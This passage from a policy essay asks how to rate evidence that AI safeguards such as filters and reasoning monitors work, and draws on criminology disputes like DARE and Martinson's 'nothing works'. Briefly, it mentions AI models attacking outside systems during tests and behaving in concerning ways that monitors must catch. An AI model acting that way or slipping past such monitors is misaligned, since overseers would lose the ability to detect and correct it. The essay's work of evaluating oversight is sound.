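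Individual case reports are weaker evidence of effectiveness. Fortune notes that OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models in September and has published more since. Each report may show which step of the monitoring process failed, but readers can't calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how many similar tasks went well and how many failures went undetected. The reports are also a biased sample, because a company can publish only the cases that someone detected.

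Reports of banned accounts have the same problem. Suppose a company announces that it banned 500 accounts for fraud. That would be an excellent result if the service had 510 fraudsters and a poor one if it had 50,000. If the company bans 1,000 the next quarter, fraud may have doubled, or the monitor may have improved. Some of the 1,000 may be the original 500 people with new accounts. The number of bans is useful evidence that the company acts on some flags, but it doesn't measure how much fraud the company prevented. To judge that, a rater would need to know at least how long each account was active before the ban, how many users came back and how many bans were mistakes.

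### Planting known cases

A company could measure most of the chain by planting harmful exchanges in the traffic it monitors. It might write 200 harmful exchanges and 200 harmless ones on the same subjects, then insert them at random times without telling the reviewers. It would record how many the monitor flagged, how many the reviewers recognised and how long they took to act. Because the company would already know which planted exchanges were harmful, it wouldn't have to search millions of exchanges for ones the monitor missed. Someone would have to intervene before a reviewer reported a planted exchange to the police.

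Planted cases don't measure deterrence or whether a ban keeps a real fraudster away. For mild harms, a company could test whether warnings work by warning a random half of the flagged users immediately and the rest two weeks later. If the first group misbehaved less during those two weeks, the warnings would have prevented some misbehavior.

### Verdicts on detection and prevention

For claims about detection, the rater adjusts the design levels to reflect how a study established which cases were harmful. A study that only counts flags rates level 1. A study that checks the monitor against cases that came to light in other ways, such as employees' reports, rates level 2. Level 3 requires both known harmful cases and comparable harmless ones. For claims about prevention, the rater uses the ordinary levels.

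A single confirmed case is enough to show that monitoring can find misbehaviour that people had overlooked, and OpenAI's internal monitor appears to have found such misbehaviour. The claims in the table need more evidence than a single case.

| Claim | Ratings of the main evidence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: monitors that read a model's reasoning flag at least half of its serious misbehaviour in real use | Level 3, fixed, developer; level 2, field, developer | Unknown | The tests used prearranged tasks, and the field check covered only cases that employees had noticed |
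| Detection: Anthropic's live monitors catch at least half of the attempts by its models to attack outside systems during tests | Level 2, fixed, developer | Unknown: too small | Even a perfect record on the three main incidents could be luck; ruling out a rate below half takes at least five |
| Prevention: blocking flagged actions at least halves the harm that AI agents cause | None in real use | Unknown | The replays suggest a benefit, but no study compared harm with and without the monitor |
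| Prevention: reviewing transcripts afterwards at least halves the harm from later incidents | Level 1, field, developer | Unknown | Case reports show long delays and some repairs, but no comparison |
| Prevention: fewer users attempt misuse on a service that they know is monitored | None | Unknown | No study compared attempts with and without monitoring |

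## Who runs the ratings, and the pressures on them

An unfavourable rating can end a programme's funding or drive away a company's customers, so raters will come under pressure about what they publish and when. Criminologists have had many disputes over this kind of pressure. Four of these disputes, two American and two British, show what can go wrong between a study and the public's understanding of it.

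### Martinson and "nothing works"

In the late 1960s a committee under the governor of New York supported a study of which prison programmes stop people from reoffending. The researchers, who included the sociologist Robert Martinson, finished it in 1970, but by then the state had lost its enthusiasm. In *Prison Reform*, a White House memo, Ryan (1975) quotes Martinson's complaint that officials had come to see the study as "a serious threat" to programmes they had already decided to run. By Martinson's account, the state neither published the study nor let him publish it, and it became available only because a lawyer subpoenaed it for a court case.

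Martinson summarised the work in a 1974 magazine article. The researchers had collected 231 studies from 1945 to 1967, and he concluded that, with few exceptions, the programmes had no appreciable effect on reoffending. He also said that some might be working but that the research was too poor to show it. On the form, many of those programmes would be rated "unknown" rather than "does not work".

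The public heard a simpler message, that "nothing works". American RadioWorks' *Go Forth and Sin No More* describes how politicians and the media took it up, and how it reached the television programme 60 Minutes within three months. Martinson had encouraged this reading in a 1973 interview, saying that the methods he examined "simply have no fundamental effect" on reoffending. According to The American Prospect's *Getting Prisons Straight* (1990), he went from obscurity to being the country's most widely quoted analyst of prison policy. The slogan suited both conservatives who wanted longer sentences and liberals who distrusted parole boards' power to decide when a prisoner was cured.

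In 1979, after studying a larger collection of evaluations, Martinson wrote in a law review that some programmes did reduce reoffending and that others did harm. Hardly anyone outside the field noticed. Ten years later the Supreme Court upheld federal sentencing guidelines that gave rehabilitation little weight, which Miller (1989), in *The Debate on Rehabilitating Criminals*, took as confirming that American prisons had abandoned rehabilitation. Researchers changed their minds sooner than the courts did. *Adult Correctional Treatment* (1998), a review from the Federal Bureau of Prisons, describes a growing number of researchers who no longer accepted that "nothing works".

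Prison sentences would probably have become longer without Martinson's article, because crime was rising and voters were angry. But the article gave longer sentences a scientific justification that the studies couldn't support. Most of the verdicts on filters, red-teaming and monitoring are also "unknown", and a hurried reader could easily turn them into the slogan that AI safeguards don't work. A rating body can make that harder by printing the reason beside every "unknown" and by giving corrections as much publicity as the original verdicts.

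### DARE and the study its sponsor would not publish

The DARE course began in Los Angeles in 1983, and the Maryland team later listed it among programmes that don't work. According to Youth Today's *A DAREing Rescue* (2001), a 1986 study reported positive results, the Justice Department then paid to take the course nationwide, and by 1992 Congress was setting aside $10 million a year for it.

In 1991 the National Institute of Justice commissioned a fuller review from the Research Triangle Institute (RTI) in North Carolina. DARE's managers expected favourable results and told their state coordinators that the study would give them "ammunition" against critics.

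A single rating would have hidden DARE's mixed results. *Past and Future Directions of the D.A.R.E.® Program* (Ringwalt, Greene and colleagues, 1994) found that 52% of American school districts used DARE and that the people who ran drug education there liked it much more than rival courses. Pupils learned more about drugs and improved their social skills, but the effects on drug use were small, and only the effect on tobacco was statistically significant. The researchers' journal article, *How effective is drug abuse resistance education* (1994), pooled eight rigorous evaluations and put the average effect on drug use at 0.06 standard deviations, which would move a typical pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

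Ringwalt and colleagues pointed out that few children of ten or eleven use drugs, so a programme has little drug use to prevent during a short study. Without other evidence, this floor effect would have been a fair reason to withhold judgement. But several other studies had followed pupils into middle and high school, where drug use is more common, and found no effect either.

The institute refused to publish the study it had paid for. Its director said that reviewers had questioned the study's "scientific validity". Youth Today reports that DARE had lobbied the institute to suppress the study, but the institute denied that pressure from DARE had influenced it. The American Journal of Public Health published the researchers' article in September 1994, and its editor said that the reviewers had all thought it first rate. In Reason's *Drug Prevention Placebo*, DARE's spokeswoman admits telephoning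 the journal beforehand, and the journal's director of publications said that DARE "tried to intimidate us".

Reviewers disagree about good papers, so the National Institute of Justice's refusal to publish the DARE study doesn't prove that the institute gave in to pressure. The flyer it issued is easier to judge. In it, the institute told readers that the study had confirmed DARE's popularity and found "considerable support for expansion". According to Reason, the flyer covered the findings on drug use in two short sentences and didn't mention the refusal to publish.

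The flyer also mentioned a new curriculum that might need a new evaluation. One researcher replied that the curriculum had changed only slightly. AI developers could make the same argument as the flyer, because a verdict on the form expires when a company substantially changes its mitigation. A company whose filter is rated "does not work" could release a new version and have the rating reset to "unknown". A rating body should therefore keep showing the old verdict, with its date, next to "unknown: expired" until somebody tests the new version.

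In 1998 the Justice Department brought DARE's leaders and critics together in Washington. The department had already decided to "mend it, not end it", in the words of one official, who explained that the programme still had strong support in Congress and among the police. In 2001 DARE announced a redesign and a large evaluation, with a $13.7 million grant from a health foundation.

That decision was easier to defend than the flyer. DARE had trained officers in most American elementary schools, and its critics thought this network might deliver a better course. Even unfavourable studies found that DARE improved children's opinion of the police. But the department would have served the public better by publishing the poor result in 1994 and arguing openly for keeping the network. A delay of several years was expensive, since estimates of the programme's total annual cost ran from just under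 $200 million to $700 million.

### The burglary initiative

In the late 1990s the British government began a Crime Reduction Programme that was supposed to fund measures backed by evidence. Its Reducing Burglary Initiative paid for dozens of local projects, and the Home Office hired teams of university researchers to evaluate them. Tim Hope, a criminologist at Keele University, led one team.

Hope (2004), in *Pretend It Works*, accused the Home Office of selecting findings that made the initiative look more successful than his team's analysis did. He argued that because ministers had staked the policy's reputation on science, officials had a reason to manage what the science appeared to show.

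This can happen without anyone falsifying a figure. Suppose burglary rises and falls by chance in similar areas and a project has no effect. The project still has an even chance of doing better than any one comparison area. An official who can choose between two comparison areas after seeing the results can make the project look successful two times in three, because it will beat at least one of them that often. With four areas, the chance rises to four in five.

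Hope had a stake in the dispute because it concerned his own team's findings. A ministry can also have a good reason to reanalyse its evaluators' data, such as applying one method to every project. The safeguard is to name the comparison areas in advance and let the evaluators publish their own analysis alongside the ministry's. AI companies and governments that hire outside testers should accept the same terms.

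### The prison programme

The British dispute with the highest stakes concerned the Core Sex Offender Treatment Programme, about 180 hours of group therapy for men in English and Welsh prisons. In *Impact evaluation of the prison-based Core Sex Offender Treatment Programme*, Mews, Di Bella and Purver (2017) compared 2,562 men who started the programme between 2000 and 2012 with 13,219 sex offenders who did not. They matched the groups on 87 factors, such as previous offences, and followed the men for an average of 8.2 years after release.

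In the treated group, 10.0% committed at least one further sexual offence, compared with 8.0% of the matched group. For offences involving images of children, the figures were 4.4% and 2.9%. Most other kinds of reoffending were about equally common in the two groups. Among 2,562 men, a difference of two percentage points is about 50 more reoffenders than expected from the matched group's rate.

This is a good level 4 study, so selection is the main remaining threat. Prison staff gave priority partly to men they thought likely to commit another serious offence, and the researchers had little data on deviant sexual interests. The treated men may therefore have been more dangerous to begin with. But they also had to be willing to take part, which could have made them less likely to reoffend. Mews and colleagues calculated that a hidden factor would have to more than double both the odds of entering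 treatment and the odds of reoffending to make their result compatible with a two-point benefit.

The study is therefore stronger evidence that the programme had no useful benefit than that it did harm. The director of the Prison Reform Trust, a British charity, also said in *PRT comment* (2017) that the results did not mean the courses had made "a whole group of people" more dangerous. Mews and colleagues worked for the ministry that ran the programme, so they would get the lowest grade for independence. But a reader would expect that conflict of interest to make the results too favourable, so it is no reason to dismiss unfavourable ones.

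The ministry had seen similar results in February 2012, when one of its analysts, Kathryn Hopkins, told officials that treated men were more likely to reoffend. Colleagues reviewed and reworked her analysis over the next two years. The published study was commissioned in December 2014, according to an official answer reproduced on Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Ministry of Justice*. According to another answer on Parallel Parliament, ministers learned the outcome in February 2017, and the report came out on 30 June, shortly after the pre-election restrictions on announcements ended. BBC News' *Sex offence researcher 'was bullied' by Ministry of Justice* reports that the ministry had stopped the programme three months before publication.

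Hopkins took the ministry to an employment tribunal. According to BuzzFeed News, which saw the judgment, the tribunal found that managers had marked her down in a 2014 review because she had raised the alarm. She received no compensation because she had brought that claim too late, and the tribunal rejected her other claims. It thought her first analysis was probably reasonable, since reruns produced the same adverse result. The ministry disputed the finding about the review and denied trying to avoid publication. It said internal and external experts had judged her work not good enough to publish.

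Checking a surprising result is good practice, and an error could have ended a useful programme. But the judgment quotes a prison service official who asked in 2012 for more time to manage "internal handling issues", which is a different reason for delay. One of the two outside reviewers had written the theoretical paper the programme was based on. He may have been right about the weaknesses he identified, but the ministry should have had another reviewer as well.

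The delay may have led to more sexual offences. About 200 of the men in the study started treatment each year. If that rate continued for five more years, and if the two-point difference was real, about 20 more men would commit a sexual offence. The ministry could have run a level 5 trial to learn whether the programme worked, instead of stopping it or leaving it alone. The programme was short of places, so prisons could have chosen among suitable volunteers by lot.

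An expert panel had accredited the programme since 1992. The panel's criteria came from research on "what works" and included a clear model of how the programme would change people, suitable methods and good delivery. These requirements are sensible, but a programme can meet them all and still not reduce reoffending. The problem extended beyond this course. The Law Society of Ireland's *No empirical data on British offender rehabilitation schemes* (2019) reports that more than 20,000 sex offenders had taken courses without a full evaluation. Similarly, a certificate that an AI company has a sound monitoring procedure would not show that the procedure works.

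### When the sponsor stops paying

Ratings also depend on whoever pays for them. The Maryland review existed because Congress required it. According to a National Institute of Justice timeline, the institute was responsible for the evaluation and funded the university team to do it. Three years after the institute refused to publish the DARE study, a report it had funded listed DARE among the failures. The legal duty to report to Congress probably helped, because it made the report hard for officials to withhold.

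CrimeSolutions had no such protection. The registry, launched in 2011, survived several changes of administration, but in 2025 the institute cut the funding for the contractor that ran it. Wheeler, a criminologist who had worked on some of the ratings, copied the whole site in case somebody switched it off, and estimates in *I scraped the Crime solutions site* that it held about 800 ratings by then.

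The original was still online in late October 2026, but the National Institute of Justice's *About CrimeSolutions* carried a notice that the page was "no longer being updated". An abandoned registry can be worse than none, because visitors will still find a programme rated "effective" even if a new trial shows that it does harm. Ratings of AI mitigations would go out of date within months, so every entry should display an expiry date that takes effect even if the staff have gone.

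Wheeler also describes a forensic science centre for which the institute had paid RTI more than $10 million. After the government withdrew its funding, RTI took down a website that he thinks had over 1,000 videos and pages. He argues that government contracts should prevent this. For a ratings body, the simplest precaution would be to let anyone copy the data from the start.

### Five possible hosts for AI ratings

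A host for AI ratings needs access to unprotected systems, steady money, independence from the people it rates, and enough speed to finish before a model is obsolete. No candidate does well on all four. The entries in the table are judgements rather than measurements.

| Host | Access | Money | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Complete | Ample | None | Days |
| An industry body | Good, if members share their results | Members' fees | Low | Slow when members disagree |
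| A government institute | Good, by law or agreement | Public funds, which a new government can withdraw | Good towards developers, poor towards ministers | Weeks to months |
| A university consortium | Poor without a developer's consent | Grants | Fairly good, depending on contracts and funding | Months to years |
| An independent registry | None of its own | Hardest to find | Best, if no developer or minister controls the budget | Days or weeks, once studies exist |

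Developers can fill in most of the form faster than anyone else, but they shouldn't write the verdicts on their own mitigations, because evaluators with a stake often report larger effects. An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum could help by persuading its members to report results in the same format. But it would find it hard to announce that a member's filter does not work, because its members fund it.

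A government institute can get access that nobody else has, especially if a law requires companies to grant it, but it may keep what it learns to itself. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the American government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that the administration would not disclose how the framework operates. Like developers, the government has good reason to keep some details secret, and publishing a test would also help developers train their models to pass it. But customers can't use a secret rating, and outsiders can't tell whether officials tested a filter well. The government could at least publish which mitigations it tested, the design of each test and the verdict.

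Governments also have interests in the results. The English prison programme belonged to the ministry that evaluated it, and a government that buys AI systems or wants its own country's companies to lead the industry has a similar conflict of interest. Having evaluators answer to the legislature instead of a ministry can reduce this problem. *Evidence-based policy in a new era of crime and violence prevention* (Welsh, Zane and Mears, 2024) describes the Washington State Institute for Public Policy, a non-partisan research body that evaluates programmes for the state's legislature and estimates their costs and benefits. For more than two decades, the state has required its juvenile courts to use evidence-based programmes. Legislators can also pressure researchers, but members of rival parties will seldom all want the same answer.

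The burglary initiative shows that a sponsor can control how the public sees academics' results, even though universities look independent. Many computer scientists also have ties to the industry. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites research in which a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some time worked for big technology companies or taken their money. A consortium would have to publish such ties and keep anyone with a direct interest in a rating from working on it, though the ties don't make these academics dishonest.

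An independent registry could be the most trustworthy host for the ratings, but it would have nothing to rate if developers refused to let anyone run good tests. Dividing the work makes more sense. A government institute would use its legal powers to obtain access to the unprotected systems. Outside evaluators would run the tests under contracts that guarantee publication, and the registry would list every test at the start and give the verdicts. A levy on developers, fixed by law and paid into a common fund, could pay for this work without letting any company choose its own rater. A legislature could still abolish the levy, but it would have to do so in public.

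Current proposals cover only parts of this arrangement. Casper and colleagues recommend that governments require an independent assessment of each leading system, with a report on the assessors' access, methods and findings. In February 2025 they found that none of seven jurisdictions had fully adopted such a rule, though China, the European Union and South Korea had done so in part. More recently, Anthropic circulated a draft bill in the US Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026). That would let new evaluators start work quickly, but developers could also seek out lenient ones. A registry that graded every evaluator's studies by the same rules would give developers less reason to do so.

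### The dispute over acting on weak evidence

Good ratings will take years to accumulate, and governments have to decide on AI rules in the meantime. Casper and colleagues argue that demanding strong evidence can serve people who want no rules at all. They quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and compare such statements with recent arguments against AI regulation.

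They also argue that the existing evidence is biased. Companies disclose what suits them, researchers study what is easy to measure, and there is no data on disasters that have never happened. Their example is the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, nine successes alone can't rule out a failure rate of 28%.

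Casper and colleagues base their proposal on a distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what companies may do, as a ban on a food ingredient does. Process regulation governs how companies do it, and Casper and colleagues include requirements to document and disclose, such as nutrition labels. They accept that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, including incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and government institutes that study risks.

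Casper and colleagues criticize, among others, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, which held that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt highly committal policies. They call its recommendations too vague and object that five of its authors had not disclosed ties to industry. Bommasani and colleagues published a more definite argument in 2025 and listed several such ties. They want policy to generate evidence as well as use it. They propose that governments encourage testing before release, require more public disclosure, monitor harms after release, and legally protect outside researchers who probe models in good faith. They also acknowledge that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used uncertainty to delay regulation.

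The two sides are therefore closer than they first appear. Both want governments to make companies reveal more, and neither thinks regulators should ignore evidence. They differ more over unprecedented harms. Bommasani and colleagues emphasise marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines, and want evidence about it to guide policy. Casper and colleagues reply that any forecast of future marginal risk is partly speculative. A government that waits for data on the first AI-assisted biological attack will get the data too late to prevent that attack.

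Casper and colleagues make a strong case for process rules, but they underestimate the harm such rules can do. They call the burden of unnecessary registration practically negligible, which is true for a large company but may not be for a small one. Documents that nobody checks can also give false comfort, as the prison programme's accreditation did. Criminology also has examples of governments acting too early, the opposite of the mistake Casper and colleagues fear. Governments spread DARE across the country on the strength of an early favourable study, and then found it very hard to stop. Acting early is safest when the measure is cheap, reversible and accompanied by a test of whether it works.

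### A grade is not a decision

Separating the grade from the decision makes much of the dispute easier to follow. A grade describes the evidence, while a decision also depends on benefits, drawbacks and how much risk people will accept. A grade of "unknown" doesn't mean a mitigation is useless, and two people can reasonably make different decisions based on it.

Suppose a filter costs $1 million a year to run and would prevent $20 million of harm a year if it works. The company should switch it on if there is more than a 5% chance that it works. Now suppose the company wants to release a dangerous model on the grounds that the filter makes it safe. The release would bring $50 million in benefits, but would cause $1 billion of harm if the filter failed. The company should release the model only if it is more than 95% confident that the filter works. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance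 that the filter works should switch it on but not release the model.

A law has to decide who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is inconclusive. The maker of a new medicine must show that it works and is acceptably safe before selling it, whereas the maker of a new chair can usually sell it unless somebody shows that it is dangerous. If AI companies had to prove that their safeguards work, a verdict of "unknown" would keep a model off the market. Under Anthropic's leaked draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, so a verdict of "unknown" would normally not stop a release.

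The evidence does not settle who should bear the burden of proof. A legislature might sensibly put it on developers for biological weapons and on regulators for rude chatbots, because the harm from a mistake is so different. Raters should not make that choice for the legislature by adjusting their grades, since voters can remove legislators who choose badly but cannot remove raters. If raters call weak evidence "promising" because they fear delay, or "unknown" because they want a model stopped, readers can no longer learn from the grade what the studies found.
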